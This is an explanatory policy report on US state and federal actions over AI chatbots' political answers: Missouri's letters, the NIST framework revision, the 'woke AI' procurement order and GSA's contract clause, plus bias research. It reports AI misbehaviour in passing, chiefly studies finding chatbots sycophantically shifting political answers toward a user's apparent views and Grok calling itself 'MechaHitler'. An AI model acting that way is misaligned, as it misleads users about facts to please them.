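On 9 July the office of Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft earns money from Missourians and, according to the office's letter to the company (Missouri Attorney General's Office, 2025), leads them to believe that its chatbot gathers facts and presents them without bias. The office argued that if the chatbot disregards "objective historical facts" to favour a narrative, Microsoft may have misled its customers in violation of the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which forbids deceptive selling. It added that Microsoft might lose its "safe harbor", the federal protection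 that online services have from some lawsuits, if the chatbot's answers were slanted.

The office asked for Microsoft's "voluntary compliance" and wanted to hear from the company if a reply would take longer than 30 days. It made four requests:

- whether Microsoft had ever had a policy or practice of designing its algorithms to disfavour people for their political affiliation or positions;
- whether it had reason to believe that its algorithms did so in practice;
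- all documents about suppressing or demoting any input in order to produce a "deliberately curated response";
- all records of the reasoning, training data, weighting and design that had led its chatbot to rank Trump unfavourably on antisemitism.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that the third request alone could cover almost every document about how a company trains a language model.

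The fourth letter, to Microsoft, asked for records that could not exist, because Copilot had not ranked Trump at all. Bailey's staff wrote that Copilot was one of three chatbots that had rated him "dead last", and cited the MRC test in a footnote, but MRC had reported that Copilot was the one that refused to give a ranking. In the Missouri Attorney General's Office press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey said only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had ranked Trump last, though he still listed Copilot among the chatbots that had given "deeply misleading answers".

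### Whether a ranking can be consumer fraud

Bailey treated the ranking as a factual error. His office cited Trump's Jewish relatives, his support for Israel, his decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem, and the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. As a point against Biden, MRC added that the Anti-Defamation League's count of antisemitic incidents rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024. All of this is relevant, but someone ranking presidents still has to decide how to weigh moving an embassy against a speech, or whether to blame a president for incidents that happened while he was in office.

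In *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, Brown (2025), a senior editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the chatbots' ranking of Trump an opinion that no judge would treat as objectively right or wrong. She also objected to the word "censorship". She argued that the chatbots had not suppressed anything Trump said, that a private company cannot violate a president's First Amendment rights, and that only Missouri's attorney general was trying to suppress speech.

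She also thought that Bailey had misread the "safe harbor" in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects a company from some liability for what other people post and does not require the company to be neutral. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, because the company's own product generates them. But losing the protection would matter only if an answer broke some other law, and an unflattering opinion of a president does not.

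Bailey's consumer-protection theory is stronger than these criticisms suggest. A company that advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly training it to disparage one party would be deceiving its customers, and a state could reasonably investigate. But the letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisement or promise of neutrality. Its only evidence of deliberate design is the rankings, and Copilot had not produced a ranking.

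States have since brought stronger claims against OpenAI under similar laws. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia planned to sue the company in their own courts, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and violated state consumer-fraud laws. Iowa's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict minors' use. These claims also concern a chatbot's words, and OpenAI may raise the First Amendment in its defence. But a court can examine what warnings a company gave and whether a child was hurt, whereas Missouri's complaint would have required it to rule on which president was best on antisemitism.

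The legality of the letters was also in question. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law does not let him use the threat of an investigation to change how a company's products rank Trump. She was applying *Vullo*, and under *Bantam Books* the phrase "voluntary compliance" would not by itself make Bailey's letters lawful.

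### The end of the Missouri inquiry

Bailey never sued the companies. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, published after he had left office, notes that no lawsuit had followed. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Missouri Attorney General requested information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*, records no step after the letters of 9 July 2025. The companies did not publicly challenge him. When Platformer asked for comment, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined or did not reply.

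Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thought the demand was legally ridiculous but did not expect its legal weakness to protect the companies. "The formal rule doesn't matter," she told Platformer, if companies have political incentives to appease officials. FIRE wrote that the letter had "no doubt" put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise ChatGPT's answers. That is plausible, but FIRE does not cite any answer that OpenAI changed.

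FIRE and Platformer noted that Missouri had led the *Murthy* lawsuit against similar pressure. But Bailey's office cited that case in its letter to Microsoft as the reason for its concern, and described the chatbots as "Factcheck 2.0", a replacement for the fact-checkers that platforms were dropping. The decree that settled *Murthy* in March 2026 placed no limits on state attorneys general.

Platformer pointed out that Bailey had not written to xAI either, even though Grok had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler". In the MRC test, Grok had ranked Trump first. There would have been good reason to include Grok in an inquiry that was prompted by a question about antisemitism and meant to protect Missourians from misleading chatbots.

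### Senator Markey's complaint about Grok

Democrats have also alleged bias. In July 2025 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to AI companies urging them to fight Trump's new executive order on "woke AI". He argued that Republicans were mistaking "fact-based outcomes" for bias against conservatives and ignoring evidence of bias in the other direction. As an example, he cited Grok's statement on 1 May 2025 that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right." If ChatGPT or Gemini had admitted to being trained to appeal to the left, he wrote, congressional Republicans would have opened an investigation.

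Markey was probably right about the Republicans, given how little it took to set off the Missouri inquiry. But Grok's statement is weak evidence about xAI, because a language model can't reliably recall its own training and can produce a confident account of it from what other people have written. Company documents or repeated tests would be much better evidence. Markey was also asking companies to resist a government demand, and his letter did not carry the threat of enforcement that an attorney general's can.

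### The Preventing AI Censorship Act

Representative Harriet Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act on 11 June 2026 in response to official pressure. The bill would let any American citizen injured by the conduct it covers sue the responsible federal employee in federal court, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). Most bills in Congress never get past introduction.

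The bill addresses a gap in the law. An 1871 law lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights, but Congress has never passed an equivalent for federal officials. Hageman had earlier proposed a general remedy for free speech violations, the First Amendment Accountability Act, and the new bill extends the idea to AI.

It would cover a federal employee who tries to get an AI provider to suppress or alter a model's output because of its viewpoint, or to change training data or a model's internal settings for the same purpose. It would also cover attempts to cut off or degrade someone's access because of their politics, and the collection of people's prompts to monitor or punish lawful expression. Covering prompt collection could matter a good deal, since people ask chatbots questions they would not post in public.

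The bill forbids more methods than existing law does. It covers coercion but also actions to "induce, or encourage" a provider, while *Vullo* leaves officials free to persuade. A NIST scientist who encouraged developers to reduce hateful content could face a personal lawsuit if a court decided that the advice was aimed at a viewpoint. So could a Trump appointee who urged a company to make its chatbot less "woke". Hageman's office cites Trump's order on "woke AI" in support of the bill but does not discuss that possibility.

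Such a case would be hard to win. Plaintiffs would need standing, which the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked, and would have to show that the official caused the change in the chatbot's answers. A change in a model's training would be even harder to trace to an official than a deleted post, because it slightly affects a vast number of answers and the company may have had several reasons for making it.

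The bill would not have stopped either investigation. Bailey was a state official, and the Constitution protects members of Congress, such as Jordan, from lawsuits over their legislative work.

### When an inquiry becomes pressure on speech

Any investigation into the suppression of speech has to ask companies about their decisions on speech, so an honest inquiry and an attempt at jawboning may start with similar letters. By the *Vullo* test, Bailey's letters are much closer to coercion than Jordan's. Bailey could take the companies to court, and he named the answer he objected to, explained why, and hinted that the companies might lose a legal protection.

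Jordan mostly asked what the government had told the companies, which is a proper subject for Congress, and did not tell them how a chatbot should answer. But he also wanted their internal messages, and employees who expect a hostile committee to read their emails may avoid writing honestly about what a model should refuse. Platformer expected officials to use documents like these to embarrass companies into changing their policies, a method it said Jordan had used for years.

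It credited such campaigns with Meta's decision to stop fact-checking political speech and YouTube's decision to stop removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. The order of events fits, but the House staff made the same kind of inference about Gemini. Both companies may have had commercial reasons or may have changed their minds. Techdirt's *Jim Jordan Celebrates Google Caving To His Pressure* (2025) made a similar charge about a letter in which Google told Jordan that companies should not give in to government pressure. Techdirt argued that Google was giving in to Jordan in that same letter, but also suspected that the company's lawyers had worded it to look like a bigger victory for him than it was.

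The 2024 complaint about Grok is a harder case. The secretaries of state asked a private company to correct what its chatbot told people, much as federal officials had asked platforms to act on false posts. They had a better factual basis than Bailey, because anyone can check a claim about election rules against the law. But a rule that lets officials point out false statements must also keep them from treating opinions as false statements, as Bailey did.

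FIRE's proposed Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency Act would require federal officials to disclose their communications about content moderation with online services, including chatbots. FIRE wants states to adopt similar rules. If such a law had been in force under Biden, Jordan could have started with the government's own disclosures instead of asking sixteen companies for five years of records. It would have done less to restrain Bailey, because he announced his demands in a press release and published the letters himself.

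## The order to remove misinformation from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

Jim Jordan and Andrew Bailey had to ask private companies for their records, but the White House could act more directly on the complaint about vague AI guidance because NIST is part of the executive branch. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Missouri's letters, the White House published an AI Action Plan that told NIST to remove references to misinformation and two other subjects from the AI RMF. The word "misinformation" does not appear in the AI RMF, though NIST had used it in the later Generative AI Profile.

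### How organisations use the framework

Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. After three workshops and two public drafts, NIST published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 as a guide for anyone who designs, buys or uses an AI system in any industry. It treats a risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do.

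The guide sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to summarise patients' notes. Under "govern", its managers decide who answers for the system, train the staff and plan how to retire it eventually. Under "map", they write down what the chatbot is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, then make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under "measure", they test it before launch and regularly afterwards, with help from people who did not build it. Under "manage", they rank the risks, choose whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and keep a way of switching the chatbot off. Governing continues throughout, and the hospital repeats the other steps as the system or its use changes.

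The tests look for seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- it does its intended job correctly and consistently, which NIST calls being "valid and reliable";
- it does not endanger people, property or the environment;
- it can withstand attacks and recover from them;
- somebody answers for it, and people can find out how it was built and used;
- people can understand how it works and what its answers mean;
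- it protects personal information;
- it treats people fairly, and its developers keep harmful bias in check.

NIST treats validity and reliability, which include accuracy, as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A hospital using the framework would therefore check its chatbot's summaries for false statements whether or not anyone called them misinformation.

The framework is voluntary. An organisation can choose which of the framework's 72 specific outcomes to pursue and how much risk to accept. The firmest advice is that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" when a system presents unacceptable risks.

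### The instruction and the text of the framework

The Action Plan was written by Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They put the instruction in a section on free speech. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, NIST was to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

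Their stated reason was that developers should build AI with free expression in mind and that government policy should not interfere with that. The censorship charge here is against the government, for using its guidance to steer private developers. Two other items in the same list concerned the political content of models. One would limit federal purchases to systems free of "top-down ideological bias", and the other would have CAISI examine Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

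Soon after the plan's release, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The January 2023 text contains neither term, nor the phrase "climate change", although it says a good deal about the environment. Of the references the plan wanted removed, only the one to diversity, equity and inclusion matches the framework's wording.

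| Subject in the Action Plan | AI RMF (January 2023) | Generative AI Profile (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No mention; covers accuracy under "valid and reliable" | Discussed under "information integrity", one of twelve risks |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Named in one of the "govern" categories and in an appendix | Discusses biased output and unequal performance between groups |
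| Climate change | No mention; asks organisations to assess environmental impact | Lists environmental impacts as a risk, with an estimate of carbon emissions |

The framework's diversity passages are mostly about the people who design AI systems and manage their risks. In the third "govern" category, NIST asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks, and to have a team that varies in discipline, experience and expertise, as well as in demographics, inform their decisions. Elsewhere it asks that the people who study a system's intended use reflect demographic diversity, and it lists diversity specialists among those who might help with design. NIST reasons that diverse teams share their assumptions more openly and notice more problems.

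The framework asks organisations to assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing their models. It also lists the amount of computing AI requires, and its effect on "the environment and planet", among the ways AI risks differ from those of ordinary software.

NIST could not safely carry out the instruction by deleting whole headings. The category that names diversity, equity and inclusion has two parts. The first is about diverse teams, and the second is about defining who oversees an AI system and what each person's role is. The Profile has no suggested actions for the first part, but it lists several safety measures under the second, including independent evaluations in proportion to a model's risks and an effort to anticipate threats such as help with weapons. Removing the category because of its title would leave those measures without a place in the framework.

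### "Information integrity" in the Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) applies the four functions to models that produce text, images, audio or video. It describes twelve risks. The eighth is "information integrity", and others include help with chemical and biological weapons, leaks of personal data, cyberattacks and sexual images of children.

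NIST uses "information integrity" to mean, roughly, whether people have good grounds to trust what they read and see. Information has high integrity when readers can tell fact from fiction, opinion and inference, see what is uncertain, and trace the information to its source. NIST uses "misinformation" more narrowly than most people in the dispute over censorship do, applying it to false or misleading content that someone produces or spreads unintentionally. It calls the deliberate kind "disinformation".

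NIST cites a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that spread widely online and briefly pushed down the stock market. It also warns that generative models can help criminals impersonate other people, and that a model's own errors can become misinformation. A separate section covers these errors as "confabulation", meaning false content that a model presents with confidence. The example there is a faulty summary of patient records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

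NIST labels each suggested action with the risks it is meant to reduce. Several of the actions for information integrity deal with provenance, the record of where content came from and who has altered it. One is to make somebody responsible for periodically reviewing provenance and monitoring incidents. Another is to measure how well watermarks, cryptography and similar methods work. A bank could use such methods to show that a video of its chief executive was fake without anyone having to judge a political opinion.

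Other suggestions give the critics stronger grounds for complaint. NIST advises organisations to reconsider how much risk they will accept in light of "public information integrity risks, including impacts on democratic processes". When they set risk levels, they should consider whether a system presents "objectionable, offensive, discriminatory, invalid or untruthful output", a list that groups lawful but offensive output with falsehood. They should also have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, an action NIST tags as relevant to information integrity as well as to weapons and security. Under a different risk, NIST suggests that developers set criteria for the questions a chatbot should refuse.

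A critic can read these passages together as something close to what the House staff feared in December 2024: a federal agency advising companies to weigh a chatbot's effect on democracy, decide what it will not discuss, and be ready to withdraw it. The passages do not name an opinion to suppress, and companies can ignore them. But they leave much discretion to whoever decides what harms a democratic process.

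### Which document would change

The instruction to remove misinformation has practical effect only if NIST applies it to the Profile. NIST has good grounds for doing so, since the Profile has the framework's name in its title and NIST calls it a companion resource. Even then, deleting only the word "misinformation" would leave "disinformation", "information integrity" and the labels on the suggested actions in place. NIST would have to rewrite much of the document to remove the subject as well as the word.

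NIST's notice about the revision describes the task more narrowly, as changing "the NIST AI RMF (1.0)". If the agency revises only that document, the substantive changes will be to the passages on diversity and perhaps the environment, and there will be no references to misinformation to delete, although that part of the instruction has the most to do with free speech. The White House may have meant the Profile and named the wrong document, or it may have meant the whole family of guidance.

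Congress requested the framework in a statute, so the president can have NIST rewrite it but could not cancel that request. The Profile's only legal basis is Biden's revoked executive order, so it is much easier to withdraw than the framework.

### The revision as of December 2026

In June 2026, NIST's main web page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, said that version 1.0 "is being revised" and still offered it for download. By August, NIST had put a longer notice above the online copy of the framework's opening section, *Executive Summary* (2023). The notice described a revised version as "in progress" and cited the Action Plan's instruction. The text below the notice was still the 2023 version.

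By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the instruction, there was no public sign that NIST had drafted a revision, opened a comment period, published a new version or deleted anything. In June, NIST's main page still listed the Profile among its guidance, and nothing suggested that the agency had withdrawn it. The Profile was never binding, but NIST continues to offer it.

NIST's new vocabulary makes the revision harder to follow. The agency now publishes its AI work under the label "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's name for all AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its old name. On 9 November, NIST (2026) invited comments until 18 December on a draft "SI Report", but that draft classifies attacks on machine-learning systems and is unrelated to the order about misinformation.

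NIST has carried out other parts of the Action Plan publicly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which cites the plan as the agency's motive, announced a report on a May meeting where more than 400 participants discussed how to respond to attacks on AI systems and to harm from misuse or malfunction. In April, the agency also started work on a new profile for operators of critical infrastructure. The profile builds on the same framework that NIST has been told to rewrite.

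If NIST follows its own rules, outsiders will be able to see what it changes. The 2023 document provides for a version number, date and description for every revision, and NIST promised to update it through a process open to all interested parties. It also expected to hold a formal review, with outside input, by 2028. The instruction is hard to reconcile with the promise of an open process, because even if NIST invites comments on a new draft, the White House has already decided what the draft must leave out.

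### State laws and contracts that refer to the guidance

A change to the framework's text could have effects well beyond NIST, because some states give companies legal credit for following it. Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, Senate Bill 24-205, targeted discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. As passed, it required companies that use such systems to run a risk management programme, with the AI RMF as one benchmark. A company that found and corrected a violation could also defend itself by showing that it complied with the latest version of the framework or a comparable one. Colorado later postponed the act's start to June 2026, and lawmakers, companies and the federal government have fought over its terms.

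The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, which took effect in January 2026, mentions the Profile by name. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with the Profile's most recent version or another recognised framework. The Profile discusses misinformation, and the Texas legislature included it in this defence four years after forbidding large platforms to "censor" users' viewpoints.

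Both laws, as passed, refer to the latest version of the NIST text rather than a fixed edition. If NIST dropped information integrity from the Profile, a company in Texas could qualify for the defence without addressing it, even though no Texas legislator had voted for the change. The effect could have been odder under Colorado's original act, because a law against discrimination would have judged companies by a framework from which federal officials had removed language on equity. The characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed" would presumably survive, since the Action Plan does not mention it, but NIST explains fairness in terms of "equality and equity".

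These laws also give the free-speech critics a better argument than they had in 2024, because the guidance is now less fully voluntary than when NIST wrote it. A company that ignores it still breaks no law, but may give up a defence that its competitors have. The benefit of that defence is modest, since other recognised frameworks can serve the same purpose and the word "substantially" leaves room to skip a suggestion.

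Companies can also make the guidance binding on one another. NIST suggests that an organisation write its expectations on provenance and security into contracts with AI suppliers, and reserve the right to evaluate their processes. A supplier that has signed such a contract is still bound by it if NIST later deletes the guidance. Internal policies also stay in place unless the firm changes them. A firm that built its checks around the 2023 text would have to choose to remove them, and many would have little reason to, particularly if they also sell in countries that expect such checks.

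### Whether contested terms belong in a technical standard

NIST's reputation rests on measurement. Engineers of any political opinion can agree on the length of a metre or test whether a cipher resists an attack. Nobody has a comparable way to measure misinformation, and officials who have tried to identify it have sometimes been wrong, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 showed. NIST's definition of accuracy allows comparison with "the values accepted as being true". That works for a thermometer, but it is unclear whose acceptance should count when the subject is an election or a vaccine. A technical agency that uses such terms lends its authority to whichever officials or companies apply them.

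The argument for removal also has some force on the other two subjects. The make-up of a company's workforce is not a property of its AI system, and a framework could ask for testers with varied knowledge without mentioning demographics. On the environment, NIST cites an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York, but concedes that there is no agreed way to measure generative AI's environmental impact. An organisation may still want to know how much power its models use, but that does not mean the figure belongs in a document that also covers nerve agents.

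The risks that NIST described, however, do not depend on its choice of words. Using a cloned voice to trick an employee into transferring money is fraud under any administration, and so is forging a letter from a tax office. A chatbot that invents a court ruling can ruin a client's case without anyone having a political motive. The Action Plan recognised part of this and, as CSET noted, called for steps to help the courts deal with evidence fabricated with AI. It would be strange for NIST to stop advising companies about fabricated media while the Justice Department learned to detect it.

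Deleting the guidance would also hurt small organisations more than the largest developers, which have their own security staff and already know about these dangers. A county hospital or regional bank is more likely to rely on a free federal checklist to learn that it should ask a supplier how its product marks synthetic images.

The First Amendment does not settle whether NIST should mention misinformation. A government may choose the wording of its own advice, so neither including the word nor deleting it censors anyone. Under *Vullo*, the constitutional problem would begin if officials used a threat to make companies follow either version. The choice is therefore mainly about drafting, and careful editing could meet most of the objections on both sides. NIST could replace "misinformation" with the specific things it is worried about, such as impersonation, forged evidence and invented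 facts. It could also keep the advice on provenance and either drop the phrase about "impacts on democratic processes" or limit it to something testable, such as false instructions on how to vote.

That would be a better document than the present one, but the White House asked for references to be eliminated and did not mention replacing them. An agency under political pressure may find it safer to cut a useful paragraph than to defend a new one.

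## The federal rule against buying "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the day the AI Action Plan came out, President Trump signed an order to carry out its recommendation on federal purchases of AI. In Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), he accused private developers, rather than officials, of suppressing facts and building ideology into their models. He wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how AI works in the private market, but was obliged not to buy models that sacrificed accuracy to an agenda. The order therefore applies to federal agencies when they buy AI, and to companies only through their federal contracts.

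### The two principles

Agencies may buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

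Trump's broad definition of DEI covers discrimination by race or sex and the distortion of facts about either, which few people would defend in a government chatbot. It also covers the "incorporation" of five concepts: critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. He named no conservative dogma. As evidence he cited three unnamed AI models. One, evidently Google's Gemini, had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Another had refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and the third had told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

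The two principles can conflict. A federal personnel officer, for example, might ask a chatbot whether training staff about unconscious bias changes whom they hire. A truthful answer would describe the studies, including those that found little effect. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject, which would make it less useful to everyone, including people who think bias training is a waste of money. David Rozado, a computational social scientist, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock write on the web page of their project, Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, that the order demands both neutrality and truth without specifying how to measure them or what to do when they diverge.

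Trump left vendors some room by telling the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, to write guidance that accounted for technical limits and was not too prescriptive. Vendors could meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for instance by sharing its system instructions or test results. On a generous reading, a company could keep a contested judgment in its model as long as it told the buyer. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays for removing the model.

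### The budget office's guidance

OMB had 120 days to write the guidance and took 141. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It is mostly about paperwork. From every vendor of a language model, an agency must request:

- the policy that describes acceptable uses of the model;
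- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can also request the model's system instructions, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, and details of any training done abroad or changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It can ask what kinds of output the vendor's content moderation and safety filters block. That is a reasonable question from a customer, but a hostile official could use the answer as a list of refusals to attack.

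The requirements applied at once to new purchases. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies, and were to amend existing contracts where practicable, before extending them at the latest. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, and work on general methods for testing AI. The last exemption keeps most of what NIST and CAISI do outside the rule.

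The AI policy researcher Merve Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too lightly. Self-evaluation is a weakness if the aim is to catch biased models, but it has an advantage for free speech, because an agency that relies on a vendor's tests does not have to decide for itself which political answers are acceptable.

Individual agencies enforce the rule. OMB told them to treat the requirements as material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It did not tell them to publish users' complaints or announce when they had made a vendor change a model, so much of the enforcement could happen without the public knowing.

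### From principles to contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government buy from, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a standard clause. It published the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March and a revised draft in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), from the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the two drafts. The final text came out at the end of September, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

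| Version | What the vendor owes | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Test it at any time with undisclosed benchmarks; suspend it until the vendor fixes the problem; charge removal costs |
| June 2026 draft | Must "ensure" that it follows the principles | Test as before, but reveal the benchmarks when penalising a vendor for bias; charge removal costs up to a cap set in advance |
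| Final clause, September 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Test for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things; suspend the model at any time; charge removal costs up to 25% of the affected order |

In March, GSA also proposed that a system "must not refuse" a government request because of its maker's discretionary policies. This would have overridden a developer's rule against helping to write malware as well as a rule against partisan jokes. The proposal raised much the same issue as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. GSA dropped the provision in June. In the same draft, GSA asked vendors for documentation consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST was by then under orders to rewrite.

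Companies objected most to promising that AI models would be neutral, which they could not control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition that said firms reselling other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells data software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether.

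GSA responded by removing the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgments, although vendors must still hand over documents about the principles on request. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, in Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*. She considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, but noted that GSA could not go further while the executive order stood. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was glad that the government would test for bias, but feared that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could come to mean whatever officials chose to call ideological.

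The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts on 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow. The clause covers safety as well as bias. A vendor must tell the government within seven days of any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or increases its bias.

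### The evidence for a left-wing slant

The complaint behind the order has a factual basis. Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, combined four methods, including standard political questionnaires and an analysis of how models write about politicians. All four pointed to left-leaning preferences in most chatbots, to varying degrees. *Beyond partisan leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put questions from American surveys to 43 models and placed most of them on the centre-left or left.

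Ordinary users notice the slant too. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans pairs of chatbot answers to thirty political prompts and collected 180,126 judgments on which answer was more slanted, and in which direction. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. People can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, so perceived slant does not prove that an answer is wrong. But that explanation fits the Republicans much better than the Democrats, who had no obvious reason to see a liberal slant where there was none. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, said that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party, according to an article carried by Jewish World Review.

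A model's political lean depends a good deal on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test, a popular quiz, and scored them from −2 (left) to +2 (right). With no information about the user, every model leaned left, from −0.42 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models also leaned left on two other sets of questions. When the user was described as a conservative Republican, the answers moved sharply to the right. Across the six models, movement to the right was eight times as large as movement to the left, and the models that had started furthest left moved most.

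Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that such audits partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. A model may answer a political questionnaire as if an academic were asking, and tailor its answers to that audience. Users who give no sign of their politics still get left-leaning answers. But this is weaker evidence that developers gave the models a fixed ideology, because the answers shift so easily with the user's apparent views.

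A model's measured politics also depend on the choice of test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites earlier work that put 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left corner of the Political Compass, but finds that models look more centrist when they choose between concrete policies. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that a model's measured position could shift with the wording of the prompt, the language and the answer format. It urges particular caution about economic scores, which rest on only 18 questions. An official who judged a vendor by a single questionnaire could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on how the test was set up.

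### What a paired-prompt test can detect

OMB suggests a different kind of test, where an evaluator sends a model two requests that differ only in their politics. Suppose the evaluator asks for a 200-word argument that voters should have to show photo identification and then, in a separate conversation, for one of the same length that they should not. The model writes both. It gives three reasons, with evidence, in the argument against the requirement. It gives two in the argument for it, and adds a warning that such laws may keep poor people from voting.

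One pair of requests proves as little as the one poem about a congressman did, so the tester repeats the test with 100 pairs on other subjects and counts the warnings. If the chatbot adds a warning only to the conservative request in 30 pairs, only to the liberal request in 10, and treats both alike in 60, it has favoured liberal requests by a net 20 pairs. The tester can compare refusals, length and quality of evidence in the same way. This method is much fairer than asking a chatbot once to rank presidents, as the Missouri attorney general's source did.

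Even a careful symmetry test cannot show whether a difference in treatment is justified. A model that argues readily that vaccines prevent measles, but only reluctantly that they cause autism, would fail the test even though the first claim is true and the second is false. The test also misses faults that affect both sides equally, such as invented statistics in both essays.

Testing a single exchange also reveals little about how a model behaves in long conversations. In *AI Pandering*, software posing as users with various political views talked to chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of the conversations. A model like that could treat both sides evenly in every paired test and still give a liberal and a conservative different accounts of the same facts.

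A test's settings can themselves produce bias. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises a test by *The Washington Post* that limited the length of answers. The share of one-sided answers fell to 16.7% without the word limit and to 9.3% without any of the newspaper's system instructions. With fringe questions also excluded, Claude gave both sides every time, but ChatGPT still leaned slightly left.

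### Rozado and Tetlock's alternative

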